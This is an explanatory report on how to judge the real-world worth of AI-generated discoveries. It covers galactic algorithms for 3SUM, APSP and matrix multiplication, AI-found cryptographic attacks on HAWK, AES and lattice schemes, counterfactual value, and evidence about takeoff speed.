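# Judging the real-world worth of AI-generated scientific and algorithmic discoveries

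## What makes a discovery true, new, useful and used

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, design algorithms, propose materials and drugs, and tune the code that runs data centres. They produce results faster than people can assess them, and it is often unclear which results change anything outside the papers that announce them. Two cases from 2026 show the difficulty. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, found a way to solve a classic problem about lists of n numbers in roughly n^1.9992 steps, where the textbook method takes n². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the proof. Claude also found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US National Institute of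 Standards and Technology's selection process for new standards (NIST, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*).

The algorithm and the attack on HAWK are both correct, but they differ in their practical effect. A computer has checked the main results about the algorithm, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack before withdrawing the scheme. The algorithm refutes a conjecture that theorists had used for decades to argue that other problems are hard, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams call it "potentially impractical". The attack harmed no system in use, because HAWK was only a candidate, but it removed HAWK from the list of schemes that software makers might one day have installed.

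Telling such cases apart requires asking separately whether a result is correct, new, important to its field, and useful at real sizes and costs, and whether anyone has adopted it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says evaluators should report correctness, novelty, significance and cost separately, along with several other qualities, because a single score hides trade-offs. For example, a system may work very independently but produce weak science.

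A few invented examples show how a result can pass one test and fail the next. An AI system might prove a theorem about tilings correctly, but the result is not new if a journal published the same proof in 1974. A table of the digit sums of the first billion cubes might be new, but no number theorist would want it. A method that settles a forty-year-old question about routing delivery vans could delight theorists but save no fuel, because it beats the old method only for fleets of a trillion vans. A timetable that would shorten a hospital's waiting list by a tenth is useful, but nobody will follow it if the hospital's software cannot read it.

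A worthwhile result does not have to meet these criteria in order. For example, a warehouse may adopt a packing rule that an AI system suggested, and profit from it, even though the rule is already in any textbook.

### Correct, new and important

Mathematics offers the strongest test of correctness. In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses this method to test AI systems on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Its checker confirms that the submitted theorem is identical to a trusted statement of the problem, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step. A proof that passes these checks is valid whether a person or an AI wrote it.

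The checker cannot test whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, so a person still has to read the statement and decide which question the proof has answered. For example, part of Erdős Problem 741 concerns the "density" of sets of whole numbers, a word with several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and that it remains open under a third.

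Most results do not come with a formal proof, and checking them takes work. In the second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. Claude took a week to devise an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. Anthropic predicts that human researchers may become the bottleneck in judging whether such results are valid, novel and useful. King thinks that using another language model as the judge would not solve this, because claims must ultimately be tested against nature or formally proved.

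A correct proof is not necessarily new. In January 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and a second AI system translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one of these problems, Problem 397, was a question from the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. The proof was sound, but the problem had been solved for over a decade. A database listed it as open only because nobody had connected it to the test question. This is why King insists that a search for earlier work cover papers, patents, preprints, databases and any other sources the model could draw on. Recombining known facts can still count as a discovery if the combination lets people predict, explain or do something they could not before.

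Importance is harder to establish, because it depends on the judgement of a field. Problem 728 was open when an AI system solved it, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes it as minor and within reach of known methods. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, thinks the same of many others that AI has solved, and says that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. He makes exceptions for three, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers and partial results. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom used problems that Bloom chose because a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and they concede that the choice is personal.

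For the empirical sciences, *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) defines discovery as new explanatory understanding. Accurate prediction alone does not meet this definition, and the paper gives the example of a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws. The definition seems right as a test of importance to a science, but too strict as a test of usefulness. A chemist who needs to know whether a compound is toxic can act on a reliable prediction before anyone explains it.

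### Useful at real sizes and costs

Theorists usually compare algorithms by asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of steps grows with the input and ignores fixed multipliers, called constant factors. If a new algorithm needs 100n steps on an input of n items and an old one needs n², the new one has the better asymptotic running time, but on 10 items it takes 1,000 steps and the old one takes 100. Both take 10,000 steps on 100 items, which is the crossover point. Above that size the new algorithm needs fewer steps, and on 1,000 items it takes 100,000 while the old one takes a million. Anyone whose lists never exceed 50 items is therefore better off with the old algorithm.

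A larger constant factor pushes the crossover point outwards. At 1,000,000n steps, the new algorithm pays off only above a million items. A smaller improvement in the exponent pushes it out far more violently. An algorithm that takes c·n^a steps overtakes one that takes n^b steps, where b is larger than a, at

n = c^(1/(b − a)).

Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it has the best known asymptotic running time but nobody uses it, usually because it becomes faster than the alternatives only on inputs larger than any real one. An algorithm that takes 100·n^1.5 steps overtakes one that takes n² steps at 10,000 items, but an algorithm that takes 100·n^1.9 steps doesn't do so until 10^20 items. *Implementation and Brief Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm* (2025) estimates that one recent method for finding shortest paths, in its worst-case form, would run faster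 than the standard method only on networks of vastly more than 10^67 points.

A benchmark gain is an improvement measured on a fixed test set or record table, while a deployment gain is one measured in a system that people rely on, after subtracting all other costs. Suppose an AI system rewrites a compression routine so that it takes 20% less time on a standard test. If that routine accounts for 5% of a company's computing, the company saves 1% of its computing, but its engineers must spend time checking and maintaining the rewrite. If that time costs more than the computing saved, the deployment gain is negative.

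Either figure also depends on the baseline, the existing method with which the new result is compared. A competent programmer might get a 20% gain in a morning from a routine that nobody had tuned, while a 2% gain over one that specialists had refined for years may be remarkable. For automated laboratories, King asks for comparisons with human scientists, random search and conventional algorithms, which guards against a result that looks good only beside a weak baseline.

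### Adopted, and what would have happened anyway

Adoption provides evidence that a paper cannot, because users face drawbacks that the paper may leave out. This evidence is still imperfect, because good methods can go unused for years and a company that builds an AI system has its own reasons to deploy what the system produces. For a warning, such as the attack on HAWK, adoption means that people act on it, in this case by abandoning a design.

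Even a result that people use may have changed little, if someone else was about to find it. The counterfactual value of a discovery is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. That difference can be uncertain, as HAWK again shows. The cryptographer Daan van Gent had already made progress towards an attack with a colleague, Ludo Pulles, and believes in retrospect that only one modest step was missing, according to Leiden University (2026). If van Gent is right, Claude may mostly have made the attack come sooner. But steps tend to look smaller in hindsight, and HAWK had by then survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

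### How much was the AI's own work, and how many attempts failed?

Those five questions are about the result, and two more are about the process behind it. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates the question of whether an output deserves scientific trust from the question of whether the workflow is as autonomous as claimed.

The amount of human help varies widely. Claude found the algorithm that opened this section in a session of 16 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) with no human input. An Anthropic employee had chosen the area but had asked Claude only to check certain cryptographic constructions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm. In the work on AES, Claude at first declared improvement impossible. A researcher encouraged it to continue, proposed the harder target on which it eventually succeeded, and sent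 three substantive prompts over the next three days. The prompts contained encouragement and no cryptography, but choosing a problem and persisting with it are also part of research.

King would settle such cases by recording who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, repaired the failures and interpreted the outcome, and weighing each intervention by its significance. Replacing a bottle of reagent should count for less than supplying the decisive idea. Channing and Ghosh add that headlines about an "AI scientist" hide the people outside the session who curated the data and carried out the experiments.

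The number of failed attempts matters because a success rate can't be calculated without the total number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced AI solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". A published denominator can also mislead. In one project, AI screening and human experts went through 700 Erdős problems labelled "open" and classed 13 as addressed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. Eight of the 13 solutions were already in the literature, which leaves five that seemed new, and nobody had independently established that all 700 problems were open.

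Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. They gave each of five AI models one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 to spend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. The scores may well understate mathematical ability, since a model that finds a correct argument can run out of money while translating it into Lean. They also apply only to models as of September 2026, with this budget. Anthropic says its HAWK and AES attacks cost roughly $100,000 each, but an average cost per discovery would also have to include spending on searches that found nothing.

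How much the number of attempts matters depends on the kind of result. A verified theorem stays true however many attempts failed before it. In a statistical study, the failures bear on whether the result is correct, because a system that tests millions of variables will find patterns that look significant by chance. King therefore wants anyone assessing the evidence to take the complete search into account. With drug candidates, where each trial costs money, a long run of failures can cost as much as the one success is worth.

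### Discoveries as evidence about takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from speeding up research somewhat to far exceeding human ability. People who try to forecast it look at AI discoveries because systems that make good discoveries may also help to build better AI systems, which then discover more. They most want to know the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. A theorem or a broken cipher is indirect evidence of this, since it shows something an AI system can work out but not whether the same ability shortens the slow and costly experiments that AI research also needs. A forecaster may therefore learn much more from an algorithm that an AI system found alone, even if nobody will ever run it, than from a profitable product that took years of human guidance.

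The evidence below starts with proofs, cost estimates and benchmarks, which people can examine without deploying anything. It then covers working systems, laboratories and clinical trials, followed by scientists' ratings and publication counts. It ends with measurements of AI research itself, which are the most directly relevant to takeoff speed.

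## Faster algorithms that are faster only on impossibly large inputs

Algorithms make a good first case because theorists can often predict how an algorithm will behave without running it. The proof of its asymptotic running time usually contains enough detail to estimate how large an input must be before the algorithm is faster than existing ones.

Some celebrated algorithms are faster only on inputs larger than any on Earth. Lipton (2010), in *Galactic Algorithms*, proposed a category for them and credited Ken Regan with the name. Lipton, a computer theorist, did not mean the name as an insult, and his first example was one of his own algorithms. For a game with n possible moves, it finds approximately stable strategies in n^(c·log n/ε²) steps, where ε is the error allowed and c is a constant. With 100 moves, an error of 0.1 and c equal to 1, it takes about 10^920 steps.

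Large constant factors can also make a fast algorithm impractical. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that a fast test exists for a very wide range of network properties, but the constants in their method are extremely large. The theorist David Johnson joked that, on any network that fits in the known universe, he would rather wait |V|^70 steps, where |V| is the number of points, than a constant number of steps if the constant was one of theirs. Other algorithms go unused because they are too hard to program. Bernard Chazelle showed in 1991 how to cut any simple polygon into triangles in time proportional to its number of corners, but programmers still prefer simpler methods that are almost as fast.

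### Strassen's method, which people do use

Lipton also listed fast matrix multiplication, and some of his readers objected. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks each and multiplied as if they were 2 × 2. Using the same method repeatedly to multiply the blocks brings the total to about n^2.81 steps.

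The trick requires eighteen additions per application instead of four. One application takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n² operations in total, compared with 2n³ − n² for the textbook method, so it needs fewer operations on any matrix with more than 15 rows. Michael Mitzenmacher, who assigns the method as a programming exercise, told Lipton that his students find a crossover point in the tens every year.

Other readers replied that the students were using a weak baseline. Modern processors can do several multiplications at once and are much faster when they read memory in order, and the textbook method can take advantage of both. One reader estimated that this made it ten times faster and calculated that Strassen's method would then need matrices of 155,201 rows to catch up, which matches the formula for the crossover point, since 10^(1/0.193) is about 155,000. Another cited a test in which a highly tuned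 library ran 38 times faster than plain code, which by the same formula would put the crossover point near 160 million rows. But programmers can tune Strassen's method too. A 2010 study cited in the discussion found that it often did not help below about 1,000 rows and saved around 10% at best at several thousand rows.

So people do use Strassen's method, but sparingly. A contributor to *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, a thread on a forum for the programming language Julia, says that people who multiply very large matrices sometimes apply one or two rounds of it before handing over to a standard library. The drawbacks are extra storage, weaker guarantees about rounding errors and less benefit on long, narrow matrices. Fast matrix multiplication in general still struggles to beat conventional methods in everyday computing, according to Weinstein (2026), in *Will fast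 matrix multiplication ever be practical?*

Strassen's method lowers the exponent by 0.19 and has small constants, which is about as favourable as such results get. Even so, its crossover point rose from 15 rows to 1,000 or more on real hardware.

### The results of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems improved the best known running times for several of the most studied problems in computer science. One is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Claude solved it in n^1.9992 steps. The same algorithm speeds up all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For a network of n points, it reduces the running time from n³ steps to n^2.9995.

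Claude's algorithm doesn't work on 3SUM or APSP directly. Theorists already knew how to translate both problems into a question about matrices, and had used the translation to argue that the matrix question must be hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that such a translation is also an algorithm, because any fast answer to the matrix question gives a fast answer to both problems.

The matrix question concerns multiplying a tall, thin N × D matrix by a wide, flat D × N matrix. The product has N² entries, of which at most N²/√D are wanted. Computing the wanted entries one at a time takes about N²·√D steps, and computing the whole product takes about N². Claude's algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063, which is less than the time needed to write down the whole product. It runs a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every branch that doesn't lead to a wanted entry.

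This construction is why the savings are so small. The method requires N to be at least D^18, so a saving of D^0.063 is at most N^0.0035. Translating to an intermediate problem about triangles in networks halves that exponent to 0.00175. Translating from there to 3SUM keeps half of the 0.00175, or about 0.0009, and translating to APSP keeps a third of it, or about 0.0006.

Theorists designed these translations to prove hardness, and for that purpose it did not matter how much of the saving they lost. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore expected better exponents to follow. Within a week, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a bound of n^1.962 for 3SUM.

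OpenAI's models improved two bounds that had less room for improvement. The best earlier method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n·log n steps, as does the standard method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The new methods reduce the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 1.6 × 10^−55 for multiplication and to 1 − 10^−13 for the Fourier transform. According to Big O Speedrun, later entries had increased these reductions to about 0.0015 and 0.001 by 12 October.

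The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, and a large body of theory depended on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens and no human input. "2^o(n)" means the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI's version has an explicit bound of 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) (Gasarch, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, 2026).

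The last result concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices can approach. After five decades of work on Strassen's idea, the best known upper bound was 2.371177. In early October OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November it published a second proof, that no algorithm can do better. Together the proofs make the exponent exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

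Computers have checked most of this. Anthropic used Lean to verify the 3SUM and APSP bounds and every earlier result they depend on, and also to formalise its 3-SAT algorithm. Big O Speedrun lists Lean proofs for the n^1.962 bound and the latest Fourier transform record. Human readers, rather than Lean, have verified a reduction of 0.0015 for integer multiplication. OpenAI's Lean proof that the matrix exponent equals 9/4 covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the written proof also allows division. Maier notes that allowing division makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions in most settings.

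### How large the inputs would have to be

None of these proofs depends on how large the constants are, so checking them in Lean does not show whether a programmer should use the algorithm. As a rough estimate, if the old and new methods had equal constant factors, n^1.9992 steps would be half of n² when n^0.0008 equals 2. This happens at n = 2^1250, or about 10^376. On a list of a billion numbers, the new method would save 1.6% of the steps.

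The table shows the same calculation for the other results. For 3-SAT, it shows the crossover point instead, assuming the multiplier hidden in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2.

| Problem | Earlier bound | New bound | Size at which the work halves, with equal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, first result | n² | n^1.9992 | 10^376 numbers |
| 3SUM, a week later | n² | n^1.962 | 8 × 10^7 numbers |
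| APSP | n³ | n^2.9995 | 10^602 points |
| Integer multiplication | n·log n | n·(log n)^0.9985 | 2^(10^198) digits |
| Fourier transform | n·log n | n·(log n)^0.999 | 2^(10^295) values |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.3712 | n^2.25 | about 300 rows |
| 3-SAT | about 1.31^n | 2^(n·log log n/√log n) | about 10^164 variables (crossover point) |

The figures for integer multiplication and the Fourier transform are extreme because logarithms grow slowly. Log n has no upper bound, but the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. Lipton (2011), in *We believe a lot but can prove little*, recalls a colleague who responded to small improvements of this kind by insisting that log n is bounded. With equal constants, the new multiplication method would save about 0.5 per cent on numbers with a trillion binary digits. The older n·log n method, which uses a Fourier transform in 1,729 dimensions,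 is itself galactic, though its inventors hoped that refinements might make it practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

The 3SUM record of n^1.962 looks different, since people do have lists of 84 million numbers. At a billion steps a second, the textbook method would take about 80 days on such a list, and halving that time would be useful. But a constant factor of 2 in the new algorithm would cancel that gain. A constant factor of 10 would move the crossover point to 2 × 10^26 numbers, and a factor of 100 to about 10^53.

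The true constants are much worse than that, at least in the algorithm that began this line of work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous". Even the simplest version of their matrix theorem starts at D = 4, which requires matrices with at least 4^18 rows, or about 69 billion. The argument behind the stated 3SUM bound applies only when D is about 4^60, and then the matrices have at least 4^1062 rows, or about 10^639. Below that size, the theorem holds only because its constant factor is large enough to cover every smaller case. Alman and Vassilevska Williams chose these numbers to keep the proof readable, so a careful programmer could surely lower them, but they would have to fall very far for the algorithm to be practical.

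The new algorithm also needs much more memory than the textbook method for 3SUM. Preparing the matrices takes as much space as time, up to a constant factor, whereas the textbook method only sorts the list and sweeps through it in order. Theorists had already improved on the textbook method's n² running time by more than one factor of log n, so a fairer comparison is with n²/log n or better. With equal constants, n^1.9992 beats n² at any size, but it beats n²/log n only above about 10^5300 numbers.

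For 3-SAT the constant is in the exponent, where it slows the algorithm more. If the constant is 1, OpenAI's bound beats trying every assignment once there are more than 65,536 variables. That is also a weak baseline, because earlier methods already solve 3-SAT with n variables in about 1.31^n steps. Against those methods, the crossover point is near 10^164 variables if the constant is 1, near 10^1,100 if it is 2 and beyond 10^11,000 if it is 5.

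Matrix multiplication differs from the other entries in the table because its exponent improves so much that only the constant factors can keep the new method from being useful. At 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than n³, so the new method would still be faster even if its constant factor were several hundred times that of the textbook method.

OpenAI's first proof allowed no such estimate. It was non-constructive, meaning it showed that good algorithms must exist without building one, so it gave "no competitive finite matrix size", as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) quotes. Within weeks, theorists had supplied explicit algorithms, including those in Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", with enormous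 constants.

The basic step of his construction computes c + 2 products of polynomials using only c multiplications, on inputs slightly longer than the originals. By his formula, taking c = 10 allows any exponent above about 2.367, which barely beats the old record, and c = 100 allows any exponent above about 2.261. To get near either limit, the algorithm has to apply the step in many variables and over several rounds, which enlarges the fixed block of numbers that corresponds to Strassen's 2 × 2 table.

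### How a galactic algorithm can still pay

Lipton gave four reasons why an algorithm that nobody runs can still be valuable. Its techniques may be useful in algorithms that people do run, later work may make it practical, computers may change, or it may disprove a widely held belief about what is impossible.

Some impractical results about error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise, later proved useful. Claude Shannon proved that codes assigned at random can approach the theoretical capacity of a noisy channel, but decoding them takes far too long. No one uses these codes, but they inspired decades of research that led to practical codes close to the same limit. Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral thesis in 1960. They outperformed other codes of the time, but the computers of the day could not practically decode them, and engineers largely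 ignored them. Researchers rediscovered them in 1996, and they are now widely used.

Gallager's codes were impractical until computers became cheaper by a large but achievable factor. Better hardware cannot make an algorithm practical if it is faster only on inputs of 10^376 numbers, because no conceivable computer could store them. The bounds for 3SUM, APSP and integer multiplication can therefore become practical only if someone finds better algorithms.

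The drop from n^1.9992 to n^1.962 in a week shows how fast exponents can now fall. But a lower exponent may come with a larger constant factor. Alman and Vassilevska Williams left out some algorithms with slightly better exponents because they were much more complicated. Matrix multiplication is a discouraging precedent. Its exponent fell from 2.81 to 2.37 over five decades, but Strassen's 1969 algorithm remained the only fast method used in practice.

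Other theorists are already reusing the techniques. Alman and Vassilevska Williams turned Claude's algorithm into a data structure that answers queries about a matrix product as they arrive, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) extends OpenAI's bound from the complex numbers to every number system in which division works. By November, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) had cited a paper that derives methods for rectangular matrices from products of polynomials. All of this reuse has been within theory so far, which is not surprising after two months.

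The clearest benefit of these algorithms is that they correct beliefs about how hard problems are. For decades, anyone who failed to find a fast algorithm for a problem could show that it was at least as hard as 3SUM or APSP and stop looking. There was little evidence that 3SUM and APSP were themselves hard. In notes published in November but written about two years earlier, Gasarch observed that many people had worked on 3SUM without success, but that this was "not mathematical evidence". He has since suggested a new conjecture, that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, and expects it to stand "at least until AI gives" a counterexample.

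The correction changes what theorists should work on. Some problems turn out to be easier than theorists thought, including one used to compare the structures of RNA molecules, although its new algorithm is also galactic. Other problems may still be hard, but the evidence for their hardness no longer holds. One of these is deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, and nobody knows whether a method much faster than n² exists. Someone may now look for one, and a simple method could be practical even though the result that reopened the question is not.

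For matrix multiplication, the correction went the other way. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2, sometimes on aesthetic grounds. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine in *Mathematicians inch closer to matrix multiplication goal* (2021). OpenAI's November paper rules out an exponent of 2. It also shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices of any size takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. At 10,000 rows that is 500 million, against a trillion for the textbook method, so no algorithm of this kind can reduce the number of multiplications at that size by more than a factor of 2,000. Maier expects no change to practical computing, but this limit applies to matrices of realistic size, so it is closer to practice than anything in the table above.

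In November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, obtained with an internal Claude model. Scott Aaronson, the quantum computing theorist for whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers. It rules out one class of quantum speed-ups that most experts already doubted. He still describes the conjecture as one of the last open problems in its area that everyone agreed was centrally important, and some researchers had built their whole programmes around it. Another computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, and later partly corrected himself.

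Aaronson's assessment seems right for the algorithms too. They are valuable for the questions they settle, and a lack of users in the first few months is no evidence against that. But the historical cases do not show that practical use will follow. Gallager's codes are famous because they succeeded, and no one has counted the galactic algorithms that led nowhere. Chazelle's method for polygons has had no practical use in 35 years. Omer Reingold's 2008 method for exploring a network with very little memory has more than a thousand citations and no practical use. A forecast that one of the 2026 algorithms will become useful needs a specific reason, such as a small constant or a simpler variant. Even with small constants, only the 3SUM record and the new matrix multiplication bound would save much work at realistic input sizes.

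### How close people already were

The counterfactual value of the 3SUM result depends on how soon someone would have found it without Claude. Virginia Vassilevska Williams tried to find out and concluded that her group would have needed about an hour of work with a public AI model to find it.

In 2019 other theorists had published several conjectures about how fast a computer can multiply a matrix by a vector when it receives a hint about the vector in advance. Vassilevska Williams was convinced that the conjectures were false. She hoped to refute them by taking a known fast method for matrix multiplication and skipping the work not required for the wanted entries. She tried this on the best-known family of methods and failed. Her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried a few more and also failed, and his notes sat untouched from March 2023. Claude's algorithm applied the same approach to Coppersmith's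 1982 method, which neither of them had tried.

After the paper came out, she gave two public Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper that proposed the conjectures. She asked them to refute the conjectures using the approach in the notes and one of the two constructions in Coppersmith's paper, without searching the internet. Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. She then asked whether the same approach would give a fast algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks, which would lead to fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Both models found one, in about 31 and 45 minutes. Finally, she asked them to draw the conclusion about 3SUM and APSP. Both did, but they expressed doubt about the result because it seemed too extraordinary.

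She also ran the first step without Akmal's notes. Each model had three attempts and neither succeeded. In one run Fable 5.1 concluded that no refutation existed along that route.

The experiment shows that the human idea mattered, and that a public model could supply the rest once it had the right papers. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened otherwise. She ran each model only once with the notes, and she chose Coppersmith's paper after she knew it contained the answer. She argues that in her prompts she gave the models nothing beyond the notes and a paper her field already used. But theorists had had both for more than three years without combining them. Neither she nor Akmal was using language models for research at the time.

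The internal model that found the algorithm had no notes and no hint, so it had to find both the approach and the method that made the approach work. This was considerably harder than what the public models did. Still, Claude may mostly have produced the result sooner than it would otherwise have appeared. Vassilevska Williams thinks other people may have had the same idea and needed only an hour or two of Claude's time to get there. As more theorists gave their unfinished notes to public models, one of them would probably have found the result.

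## Cryptographic weaknesses measured against the keys people use

Standards bodies publish the key sizes that browsers, banks and phones use, so anyone who can estimate the cost of an attack at those sizes can compare it with what a criminal or a government could afford. By contrast, it is hard to say how large an input must be before a faster 3SUM algorithm is useful, because different people have different lists.

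Cryptographers express the work needed to break a scheme as a power of two. A scheme with 128 bits of security should take about 2^128 operations to break, and each bit lost halves the work. A million computers that each perform a billion operations a second would need about two weeks for 2^70 operations, 38 years for 2^80 and 10^16 years for 2^128. Cryptographers call a scheme broken if any attack takes less work than its intended security level. An attack that lowers the work from 2^128 to 2^120 operations would therefore count as a break, even though nobody could carry it out.

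In *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, Birch (2026) reports that AI coding agents helped set two factoring records in September, first with an 862-bit number and sixteen days later with an 896-bit one. RSA, one of the two main methods that secure web connections, depends on factoring being hard, but the RSA keys in real use have 2,048 bits. By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, factoring a number of that size takes about 30 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit one. The agents adapted an existing algorithm to run on many graphics chips, and better code alone will not make up that difference.

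### HAWK's test version and the versions meant for use

Claude's attack on the signature scheme HAWK came from new mathematics and made a much larger difference. According to Birch, the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38.

That is a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. Birch estimates that the new attack takes a few hours on a single server. If it takes three hours, the old attack would have taken the same server about 23,000 years, or 23,000 such servers a year. Before, a government could have broken the test version at great expense, and now anyone who can rent a server could do it.

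Designers release small test versions for researchers to practise on, and the versions of HAWK meant for use have larger keys. Birch says the attack generally cuts key strength roughly in half. On that basis, breaking a version designed to withstand 2^128 operations would take about 2^64, the original level of the test version. If its strength fell only in the same proportion as that of the test version, which dropped from 64 bits to 38, breaking it would take 2^76 operations, about 4,000 times more. Either would take more than a few hours on a server, but both levels are too low for signatures that people may rely on for decades.

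The designers could have restored the lost strength with larger keys, but these would have made HAWK slower and bulkier, and it was competing with other candidates partly on speed and size. This is probably why the designers withdrew it over an attack that nobody had run against a full-size key.

Claude's other July attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on a version of the AES cipher with seven rounds of scrambling. The attack doesn't work on the AES in everyday use, which has at least ten rounds, so AES users had no reason to change anything.

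### A quantum attack that needs more than 2^1000 operations

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two new US standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both belong to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand the large quantum computers that may one day exist and could break RSA. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of the papers describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind both standards, and that the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. ML-KEM matters far more than HAWK did because it already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare.

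Anthropic had shown its results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack "galactic". When a scheme builds its keys from a fixed number of blocks of size n, the attack runs in time n^O(log n).

This formula alone can't show whether the attack is dangerous, because it leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified. Both standards use blocks of size 256, so if that constant were 1, with base-2 logarithms, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations, which would be alarming. The review group estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the standards. The constant must therefore be more than 15, if smaller factors are ignored. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are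 far from feasible.

The attack's advantage grows with block size, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by using more blocks of the same size. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers. Separate work has used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers, but the gain is again slight and asymptotic.

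Anthropic nevertheless said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. This is compatible with the assessment of the review group, which estimated how hard the attack is now and expects people to improve it, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Cryptographers had accepted the extra structure in these lattices because it makes schemes efficient, knowing that it might offer more ways to attack them, and the paper shows that it does. A small loss of confidence seems right for standards that must protect some secrets for decades.

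The group still advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily than the new ones. The group also recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics.

### The rumour that AI had broken RSA

For two weeks before the papers appeared, rumours spread that AI had broken widely used encryption. Martin reports that people on social media falsely claimed that RSA had been broken. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA.

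Another rumour was that AI models had nearly settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that even a proof that P equals NP would threaten cryptography only if the resulting methods were fast enough in practice. A rumour gives no method, key size or operation count, so nobody can judge whether an attack would be fast enough.

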